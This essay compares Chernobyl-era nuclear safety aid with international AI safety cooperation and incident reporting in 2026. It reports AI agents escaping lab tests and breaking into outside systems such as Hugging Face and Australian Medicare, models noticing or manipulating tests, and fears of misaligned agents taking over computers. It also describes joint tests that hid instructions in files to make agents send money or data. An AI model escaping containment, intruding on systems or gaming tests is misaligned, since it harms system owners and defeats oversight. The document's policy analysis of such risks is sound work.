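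Chernobyl is much stronger evidence than the AI incidents of 2026 that one country's weak safety practice can seriously harm others. It is weaker evidence for the economic explanation that countries take too little care because some of the harm falls abroad. About three quarters of the significantly contaminated land was inside the Soviet Union. Under the basic model, the Soviet government would have taken about three quarters of the ideal care, but it took far less. Production targets and secrecy explain more of its carelessness than indifference to people in other countries does.

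The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 changed these shares, although the reactors stayed the same. Belarus, whose border is a few miles from Chernobyl, was now a separate country from Ukraine, which had only about a fifth of the contaminated land. Independent Ukraine would therefore bear a smaller share of the damage from an accident at its reactors than the Soviet Union would have, and it had much less money to make them safe.

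### Treaties and peer reviews

Five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One of them, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, covers accidents that could send a significant amount of radioactivity across a border. A state that has such an accident must immediately tell the countries that may be affected when and where it happened and what kind of accident it was. It must then keep supplying information that helps them protect people. It can notify them directly or through the IAEA, which also passes the information on to other members.

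The convention sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" release and no penalty for failing to report one. In 2017, other countries learned of a release of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel, when their own monitoring stations across Europe detected it. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large fuel-reprocessing complex, but Russia denied that the complex was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify did not apply.

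The other convention deals with emergency help. A state can ask the IAEA or other states for experts and equipment. Those asked must promptly say whether they can provide them and on what terms, but they may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and, unless it has opted out of this duty, deals with any legal claims against the helpers. This protection covers emergencies but not routine work to make reactors safer, and this gap later caused trouble for the aid programme.

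The companies that run reactors had their own reason to act, since an accident at one plant could turn voters against nuclear power everywhere. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on a body that American operators had set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other plants spend two or three weeks at a plant, where they watch people work, interview them and compare what they find with the association's standards. The plant's managers then plan how to correct the weaknesses, and reviewers return to check their progress.

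The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) keeps its reports on plants confidential. Staff can be more candid when regulators and journalists will not read what they say, but outsiders cannot judge how good a plant is or whether its managers ignored WANO's advice. WANO also paired plants in Eastern Europe with Western ones so that staff could learn from colleagues who did the same job.

Governments went further in the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Each member must have a regulator whose work is effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear energy, and must review the safety of its existing reactors. A member that cannot upgrade an unsafe reactor should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects. Every three years, members report on their compliance, send each other written questions and meet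 to discuss the answers.

The convention has no penalties, so it relies on embarrassment. Every country with Soviet-built reactors eventually ratified it (Van Oudenaren, 2001, *The Limits of Conditionality*). Its allowance for energy needs made ratification easier, because a government could ratify and still keep a dangerous reactor running for years.

### The Munich plan and the Nuclear Safety Account

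Western governments could do little about the reactors until communism collapsed and inspectors gained access. IAEA teams that visited Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant in 1990 and 1991 found incomplete operating procedures, poor radiation protection and no structured training. They told the government it was imprudent to keep running the reactors in that condition. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, an accident at a plant near St Petersburg in early 1992 showed that donors badly needed to coordinate their help.

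At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 countries agreed on a common plan for Soviet-designed reactors. Western experts considered about 25 of them, the RBMKs and the oldest pressurised-water reactors, too poorly designed to upgrade economically. Donors would pay for quick improvements to these reactors and press for their closure, while helping to modernise the newer designs for longer use. But the plan set no closure dates and did not make aid depend on closure.

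The Nuclear Safety Account, which the G7 set up in 1993, partly filled this gap. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which finances projects in former communist countries, managed the account and attached conditions to its grants. Bulgaria received ECU 24 million (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro) and promised to close two reactors at Kozloduy by the end of 1997 and two more by the end of 1998. Lithuania received ECU 33 million for its two RBMK reactors at Ignalina. It agreed not to run the older one beyond mid-1998 without a new licence, and not to run either beyond the life of its existing pressure tubes. In 1995 the fund also started work at Chernobyl, where other reactors were still running.

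Much of the money paid for ordinary precautions. Kozloduy got fire protection, better control-room equipment and an emergency water supply, and its staff worked with a French plant. Germany gave Kozloduy spare parts from a closed East German power station. Ignalina got fire protection, a training simulator and environmental monitors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trained foreign inspectors alongside its own.

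By November 1999, donors had contributed about $1.9 billion. The EU gave the most, and the United States gave $545 million. Some plants still had wooden fire doors, but GAO found that some American spending had little to do with reactor safety. The Department of Energy had spent about $1 million on offices in Paris and Tokyo and about $10,000 on robotics equipment for a demonstration that Ukrainian officials had not asked for.

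### Which reactors closed

The table covers the 25 reactors that GAO listed as the most dangerous in 2000.

| Reactors | What donors first sought or obtained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | Closure by 2000, under a 1995 agreement | Closed December 2000 |
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | Closure by the end of 1997 | Closed at the end of 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | Closure by the end of 1998 | Closed at the end of 2006 |
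| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | New licence needed for unit 1 from mid-1998; no replacement of pressure tubes in either | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
| Bohunice 1 and 2, Slovakia | Closure by 2000, as a condition of a loan | Slovakia turned down the loan; closed at the end of 2006 and 2008 |
| 15 reactors in Russia | New licensing procedures, but no closure dates | All still running in 2009; the first closed in 2016 |
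| Metsamor 2, Armenia | Early closure | Still running, with its life extended to 2031 |

Nine of the 25 had closed by the end of 2009, but none of the dates for Bulgaria had held. Van Oudenaren explains that donors wanted safety improvements quickly and so paid out the grants early, which left them no instalments to withhold when Bulgaria broke its promise. In 1998 the EBRD accepted the delay. The economics of public goods predicts that donors do best to trade help for a binding commitment, but Bulgaria's commitment was not binding in practice.

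The prospect of joining the EU was more effective. In late 1999, as the EU was deciding whether to open membership talks with them, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to new closure dates for old reactors. Lithuania and Slovakia closed their remaining old reactors on schedule after joining, although Van Oudenaren had warned in 2001 that the three countries might break their promises once they were members. Donors also helped to pay for dismantling the plants. EUbusiness reported that a later EU audit found delays and financing gaps in that work, though national authorities said that the plants had closed irreversibly.

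Russia did not want to join and disagreed that its reactors were unsafe. It accepted an EBRD grant in 1993 but soon broke the conditions. The aid was too small for Russia's needs to give donors much influence. Russian officials called closing the RBMKs "pure fantasy", according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994).

### What the official evaluations found

Aid moved slowly at first. By May 1994, donors had pledged about $785 million, but completed projects accounted for only $57 million, or 7%. Western contractors feared that victims would sue them after an accident at a plant where they had worked. The organisation that ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, which managed the American aid, refused to do risk-reduction work in the former Soviet Union without better legal protection.

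In 1994, GAO could not establish whether the aid had made reactors safer. Donors had paid mostly for training and studies, whose effects are hard to measure, and they lacked reliable data on the Soviet equipment to compare safety before and after. Experts who had visited Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant thought it was safer, but an IAEA official worried that the Bulgarians' commitment to safety had declined as Western staff left. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) reported that none of the most dangerous reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one.

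In 1998, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, was harsher. It found that the European Commission had spent less than half of the ECU 850 million allocated to nuclear safety in the East, and that nobody could tell whether safety had improved. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked*, the Commission had awarded about a third of its technical assistance without competitive tenders. Some Western consultants had charged Western rates but hired East European experts, whose fees were about a fifteenth as high.

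The Commission accepted that its programmes were slow and short of staff, but said that the auditors had misunderstood their purpose. According to *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, the Commission put the cost of closing or modernising all 65 reactors in the region at €50–60 billion, while the EU was giving about ECU 100 million a year. At that rate the work would have taken at least 500 years, so the aid could only help other governments do their own job better.

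By that standard, the results look better. Experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in 1999 and concluded that operations had improved and regulators had become stronger. Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had made the most progress and Russia the least. In 1997, an international panel had criticised Lithuania's regulator for not fully understanding its responsibilities. Two years later, the regulator kept Ignalina's older reactor offline for several months after maintenance until the plant had finished certain safety work. This is one of the clearest signs that training and advice changed how an institution behaved, although EU pressure on Lithuania was also growing.

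Van Oudenaren suggests that the upgrades may have prevented a second Chernobyl, but acknowledges that nobody can prove it. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that they did. Suppose each of the 25 reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year. The chance of ten years without one would be about 78% if the aid achieved nothing and 88% if it halved the risk.

The aid did not have to reduce risk much to be worth its cost. Belarus has estimated its losses from Chernobyl over 30 years at $235 billion. If another accident would cost that much, $1.9 billion of aid pays for itself by lowering the chance of one by about 0.8 percentage points in total. Fire protection, working alarms and trained operators at dozens of reactors plausibly lowered it that much, but the evaluations do not show this directly. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2026 that the Commission still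 mostly tracks what its projects deliver, such as equipment or training, and rarely whether safety improves as a result.

### Did the aid keep dangerous reactors running?

Several experts told GAO in 2000 that the aid had encouraged countries to keep their worst reactors open. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister said foreign help was enabling his country to modernise its reactors, including those donors wanted closed.

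Paying for safety upgrades can give a plant's owner a reason to keep its reactors open. The owner of Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant paid ECU 57.8 million of the ECU 125.1 million cost of a safety programme. It then became reluctant to close the upgraded reactors, and by 1995 Bulgarian officials were talking about running them for many more years. Managers at Bohunice in Slovakia also said they needed to keep their reactors open to recover the cost of upgrades. Bankwatch's *Critical Review of the Ukraine NPP Safety Upgrade Program* (2012), a study for a network of environmental campaigners, claimed that some European-financed upgrades in Ukraine were necessary only to extend the reactors' lives.

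The four oldest reactors at Kozloduy ran for a combined 26 years past the closure dates Bulgaria had promised. After the 1993 agreement, units 1 and 2 ran for about nine and a half years instead of four and a half. If they would otherwise have closed on time, the upgrades had to cut the yearly risk of an accident by more than half to make Bulgaria's neighbours safer overall. For units 3 and 4, the risk had to fall by almost 60%. A lab that responds to safety aid by going faster poses a similar danger, though at Kozloduy the extra exposure came from running old reactors for longer.

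But Bulgaria made its promise to get the aid. Without the money, it would still have needed the electricity, and might well have run the same reactors for just as long with worse fire protection. In that case, any reduction in the yearly risk was a gain. Van Oudenaren calls the outcome second best. Prompt closure would have been safer, but upgrades and continued pressure were better than demanding closure and doing nothing in the meantime.

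Two cases support this reply. Armenia restarted its reactor in 1995 with Russian help, after Western donors had provided little immediate help and insisted on closure. In Slovakia, the EBRD offered a large loan to complete a newer plant if the government closed two old reactors and raised electricity prices. Slovakia refused and turned to Czech and Russian lenders. Donors who withhold help, or set conditions that a government will not accept, may lose their influence to a less demanding supplier.

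Armenia has since become the critics' best evidence. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU, while officially seeking the closure of Armenia's nuclear plant, allocated more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator between 2014 and 2024 for safety upgrades and even for extending the reactor's life. The Commission did not check whether the plant, which sells electricity, could have paid for the work itself. If it could have, the aid may have gone mostly to safety work that Armenia would have funded anyway.

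### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the 1990s, donors and recipients were no longer military enemies, but there is an older and much smaller case of safety help between states that were. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The aim was to stop a rogue officer, an ally or a thief from using the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. American officials had good reason to want the Soviet Union to adopt them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

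The speech disclosed the idea and the fact that it worked, but not the design. Detailed plans could have revealed how American weapons were wired or how to defeat the locks. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, though each decided for itself what that required.

The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but the public record does not establish that the American disclosures prompted this work or that Soviet engineers used the information. Soviet leaders already wanted tight control over their officers and had long kept many warheads apart from the troops who would fire them. The case shows that a government can share a safety idea with an enemy without giving up much, but it is weak evidence that the enemy will act on the idea.

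### How far the comparison with AI holds

Sweden could detect Chernobyl without Soviet cooperation. The mix of radioactive substances can show whether they came from a reactor or a bomb, and weather records show where the wind came from. An AI agent may leave no comparable evidence of its origin. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had broken in, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI. Without independent detection, a duty to notify and the proposed AI incident hotlines depend far more on the lab's honesty and attentiveness. Labs and their governments would need to keep logs that an investigator could check afterwards.

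Reactors are also few, large and fixed. Donors knew of 59 Soviet-designed reactors at 18 plants, and could see whether each one was still running. When Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl, the danger there was largely over, except for the waste. A lab can similarly withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight or stolen model. The comparison therefore works better for a lab's tests and internal use, which take place on computers the lab controls, than for models it has released.

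The nuclear programme helped despite its slow pace, because the same reactors kept running for decades. A fire alarm that arrived at Kozloduy two years late was still useful. An AI programme that had completed 7% of its projects after almost two years would have prepared tests and safeguards for models that hardly anyone still used. Help with monitoring, incident response and staff training would stay useful for longer, since a lab can apply it to each new model.

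Western engineers also knew how to build a safer reactor because they had been running some for years. They could identify a missing containment dome and explain why it mattered. Even the most careful AI lab has no comparable example of a safer system to offer for its most capable systems, and its own agents may escape from tests.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) would be hard for AI labs to copy because they compete more directly than electricity companies do. Electricity companies in different countries rarely compete for the same customers, so a French engineer could explain a mistake to a Bulgarian colleague without losing business. AI labs sell similar products around the world and hire each other's staff. Confidential peer reviews like WANO's might still work if reviewers looked only at containment and monitoring, and if labs believed that a disaster at one company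 would bring strict regulation or a loss of public trust to them all. Reviewers might also want the protection from lawsuits that Western contractors demanded in the 1990s.

Better reactor safety does little to help a country build a better bomb, so donors could share fire protection and training methods without strengthening a military rival much. But the help also made old reactors worth more to their owners, and the EU's nuclear loans are explicitly allowed to support efficiency as well as safety. In AI, safety and capability can be much more closely linked. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities to work, so a government could not share the measure without sharing the capability.

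How much safety help also improves a lab's capabilities depends on the kind of help. Like fire doors in a nuclear plant, an isolated test machine, a reliable log and someone on call at night improve safety, but they teach a lab little about building a stronger model. A training method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to companies and armies, so governments will find it much harder to share with a rival, even if it would prevent more accidents.

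## The record of cooperation and safety capacity-building

Governments that cooperate on AI safety mostly work on how to test models, which reveals less than sharing a training method would. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up a network of government institutes for this purpose. China is not a member.

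In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, hosted by the American institute, CAISI. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out safety, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the network's work largely as a way to build public trust so that more people adopt AI. Two months after the meeting, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

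### Three joint tests

The network's first joint test, in November 2024, was a pilot. In the second, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest tested agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led another, on hacking, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

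For the first part, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could get wrong, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

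The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not affect a real bank or website. Simulated tools would also have prevented the accident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, when a model under test attacked a real software project. But simulation makes a test less realistic, and some agents noticed that they were being tested.

The larger model, whose weights are closed, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight model passed 23%. Not every failure was unsafe behavior, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes also ran each test only once. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a model's score in one language by about eight percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of real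 differences.

Two other models graded the agents' work, and people then checked it. One grader disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the graders were too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed the request as harmless. These errors matter outside the exercise because frontier labs increasingly use AI to oversee AI, as Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore Consensus.

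UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that scores on its hacking tests depended on the set-up. One of the two models did worse when testers raised the randomness setting, while the other hardly changed. It also reports that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

The institutes ran the exercise to improve their methods and did not name the models, so buyers and regulators could not use the results to judge any product. Its lessons contributed to a broader effort to agree on good practice. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guide, which NAAIMES (2026) wrote for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI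 measurement* (2026) says that members will focus on agents next.

A shared method lets one institute rely on another's results, which saves work. It is less relevant to how a lab contains a research model before outsiders test it, which was the bigger problem in 2026.

### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese researchers and companies take part in the scientific meetings that Singapore hosts. After the second meeting, in May 2026, staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People from several of the network's institutes and from CAICT, the Chinese body that runs safety benchmarks, also contributed.

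Bengio and colleagues agreed on what to study. On loss of control, they gave priority to tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and to ways of checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They also added a fourth field of research, on how society can withstand failures, because prevention had shown gaps. One priority in this field is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

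A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Two of them are "least privilege", which means an agent gets only the access its task requires, and "interruptibility", which means people must be able to stop it. Both address what went wrong in 2026 and are specific enough for a lab in any country to adopt.

But the Consensus is a non-binding research agenda. Bengio and colleagues write that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Fiercely competing companies could sign up to it partly because it required so little of them.

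### Programmes for countries without frontier labs

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. That September, China promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, but donors had not yet provided the money.

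These programmes are mainly about access to AI. A seminar on using AI in farming may be useful, but it doesn't build safety capacity or protect a country from accidents that start abroad. China has since launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), headlines about President Xi Jinping's speech at the launch were mostly about openness, which observers took to mean open-weight models, and largely left out his call to keep AI "always under human control".

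Poorer countries have asked for help with testing AI systems. The development research organisation IDinsight (2026) reports that officials at UN meetings in Geneva that year repeatedly raised the lack of a dependable way to evaluate the systems they were putting into clinics and welfare offices.

Kenya's part in the third joint test is a small example of how such help can work. Kenyan staff wrote ten fraud tasks, translated the test set into Kiswahili and graded the results. Singapore ran the tests on its own software and gave the other institutes detailed grading instructions. The Kenyan staff got practice in testing that they can use on any model their government wants to buy, and the network got tasks that its richer members hadn't thought of.

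### The United States and China in 2026

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, but that their governments have cooperated much less. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

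Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and planned follow-up talks for September. Before those talks, Chinese state television published two conditions: the United States should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should show that any rules also bind American companies, including through third-party audits. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, ruled out a pause in development "because the Chinese won't pause".

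A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents would try to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

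He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

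Amodei also wanted the United States to slow China down, partly by keeping US restrictions on sales of advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He thought labs could slow down together without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". That may have reassured Washington, but China would have had to accept both restraint and second place.

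China's foreign ministry replied within days that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Neither response addressed the danger he had described. But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries needed more dialogue on AI.

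Trump also rejected the slowdown. According to Zheng, he argued that the United States had to stay ahead and that people were exaggerating the risks. Amodei's other main audience had rejected the plan for the opposite reason, that it would keep America ahead.

Even so, after Trump hosted Xi later in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes the channel and cites a White House fact sheet as the source.

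The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Xi had already used those words when he launched his new organisation, so they were hardly a concession. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026).

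The written record contains an American announcement of a dialogue and a hotline, and a general Chinese statement about human control. The only evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement. None of these commitments requires either country to slow down or open a lab to inspection.

### Proposals on the table

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, had proposed such a hotline before the September talks, though it acknowledged that earlier hotlines between the two countries had a mixed history. It wanted American officials to begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and taking questions. The two sides would then define a "genuine security threat", starting with a narrow definition, and set up a working group of officials, scientists and companies to compare how they test and restrict models.

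Test methods are the easiest part to exchange. The network has published its guide, so a Chinese institute can follow it without joining. Comparing results is harder because each side would have to disclose what its own models can do.

The think tank also wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, and thinks the United States might gain by publishing even if China doesn't. American companies use Chinese open-weight models, so a technique that makes those models safer would protect Americans too.

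Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, as summarised by Zheng, makes a more modest case. Each country would first improve its own testing, risk detection and incident response, for its own reasons and without having to copy the other's system. Officials and experts would then explain their work to each other so that neither side misread the other. China has experience with registering models and labelling AI-generated content, and the United States with testing frontier models and alignment research.

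Sheehan's approach could survive a bad year in relations between countries, because most of the work happens within each country. It would mainly correct ignorance, such as a government's belief that its labs are safer than they are. But in the basic model of safety effort, a country that counts only its own losses still takes too little care.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a binding pact between governments that expect each other to cheat. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in AI research that AI does by itself, more attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, specified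 kinds of development would slow or stop.

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that the likelihood and consequences of exposure be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a government values secret development at $10 billion, and exposure would cost it $30 billion in lost trade. It would have reason to comply only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. Satellites and chip sales might reveal a large new data centre, but only the lab would know that its model had tried to manipulate a test. The pact would therefore need inspectors to check for the most important signs, and neither country has agreed to admit them.

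### Does sharing safety research help a rival?

A government may refuse to share safety research with a rival because it would also make the rival's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes models less likely to produce harmful answers and also makes them better products.

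Some invented figures show why a government might keep such a method to itself. Suppose country B has a training method that would lower a rival's chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, reducing expected damage by $1 billion. If B would bear a fifth of the damage, sharing the method saves it $200 million. But if the method also makes the rival's agents more useful, and B counts that as a $500 million loss, B won't share it. Now suppose B has a better way to log what agents do, which lowers the risk by half a percentage point and helps the rival's products very little, at a cost to B of $20 million. Sharing it saves B $100 million in expected damage, so B should share it.

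The Center for American Progress replies that alignment techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, and that withholding one only raises the risk that someone else builds an uncontrollable system. The second point is sound, but the first is doubtful because customers pay for agents that follow instructions, and even a temporary lead can be worth a lot in a race. Bengio and colleagues are similarly optimistic in the Singapore Consensus, writing that sharing much of this research has "little to no competitive cost".

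Bucknall and colleagues are more useful here because they ask, for each area of possible cooperation, whether it would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | What rivals could share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; a partner hides a flaw in a joint tool |
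| Protocols | Common procedures, safety frameworks and definitions of an incident | A state pushes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A partner tampers with shared systems or uses shared computing power to build something dangerous |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers, and research on what makes a test reliable | Methods that bring out a model's full ability also improve it; cyber tests reveal a country's weak points |

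They judge verification and protocols easier than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two.

Verification can be fairly safe because it checks a claim that a country has already made. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, allowed only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so visitors saw little beyond what the hosts had agreed to show. An AI equivalent might confirm how large a training run was without revealing what the lab was training. A hidden flaw in the verification tools is a serious danger because a cheat could use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find faults.

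Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. They include shared definitions for incident reports, of the kind the US-China hotline needs. Labs could even share some instructions for protecting model weights, as long as each kept the details of its own security private.

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities carries risks that are easy to miss. Testers use techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and these can also make products more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have built this technique into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress. To test how well AI could attack a country's power grid, researchers may need to know how the grid works.

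Testers can reduce the danger by choosing what to publish. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about the purpose and method of tests. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive details, such as biological and cyber test data and new ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

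The network has worked mostly on evaluations, one of the two harder areas, but its members are on fairly good terms, so its success is weak evidence that rivals could do the same. Rivals could more easily cooperate on testing the systems that monitor AI. Bucknall and colleagues think this carries less risk than testing the models themselves, and poor monitoring was a major cause of the 2026 accidents.

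"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares the dangers of sharing different kinds of safety work, but not the benefits. For example, a common definition of an incident is safe to share, but it might prevent very little by itself. The paper dates from April 2025, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems during a lab's tests. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, who had already argued for cooperation. Its ranking of which work is safest to share looks sensible, but no government has tested it by sharing research with a rival and tracking the results.

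Zheng would leave out model weights, trade secrets, sensitive training data and anything that directly improves dangerous abilities. Most of the precautions that would have helped in 2026, such as disconnecting a test machine, are not on that list. But a rival may use the safety it gains to go faster, as the race models predict.

### Sovereignty, large labs and poorer countries

Common rules also leave countries less freedom to experiment. If every government adopts the same bad test, none can learn of the flaw from a neighbour that did something else. As a partial solution, Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on outcomes instead of actions. A rule could require a lab to detect an escaped agent within an hour and let each country decide how. Notification rules restrict countries even less, because they apply after an accident and don't limit what a lab may build.

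Critics of Amodei's plan worry more about who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Zheng notes that American labs kept releasing stronger models while issuing their warnings. He thinks the danger is real, but doesn't rule out that the labs also use talk of safety to strengthen their position.

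Rules can protect large companies even if nobody intends it. If independent evaluators cost every lab $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, and one with $200 million would pay 10%. Governments could exempt labs whose models are well below the frontier, or pay for the evaluators themselves. They could also stop letting the leading labs design the rules, which would answer Karpf's argument better than an exemption. But officials need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside those labs.

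Poorer countries often struggle to find staff for testing. In the joint test, the AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so institutes that work in those languages cannot rely as much on automated grading. Human review is still manageable. Testing two models on 156 tasks each produces 312 records, which one person could review in about 52 hours at ten minutes a record. France's institute advises testers with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with a light version. Some countries may reasonably conclude that they need to test a hospital chatbot and can leave frontier models to others.

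Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to suspect that safety rules will slow their access to AI. A programme that offers computing power or useful software along with the training would ease that suspicion. It would also cost more, and the donor would have to check that the safety part wasn't dropped.

### A notification scheme, worked through

A shared scheme for reporting incidents combines several of these proposals and needs little trust. Any such scheme has to settle what counts as an incident, who hears about it and how soon. One version, invented for illustration, could work like this:

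| Deadline | Who reports to whom | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after a lab suspects that its agent entered an outside system without permission | The lab tells the system's owner and a contact point in its own country | Times, addresses used, systems reached, and whether the agent is still running |
| 24 hours after that | The contact point tells its counterpart in the affected country | The same details, and a named person at the lab |
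| 14 days after the first report | The lab tells both contact points | The cause, the data the agent reached and the relevant logs |
| 14 days after a near miss | The lab tells its contact point, which informs all members | What happened, without the company's name |

In the Australian Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard of the intrusion in mid-August instead of on September 10, and the warning would have reached a staffed contact point instead of only a public inbox.

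Like the EU's deadlines, the scheme would not have shortened the eight weeks it took OpenAI to notice the intrusion. To shorten that delay, labs would also have to review their test machines' outside connections, say once a week. If a review had caught the intrusion, Australia would have known about it within about eight days instead of 84.

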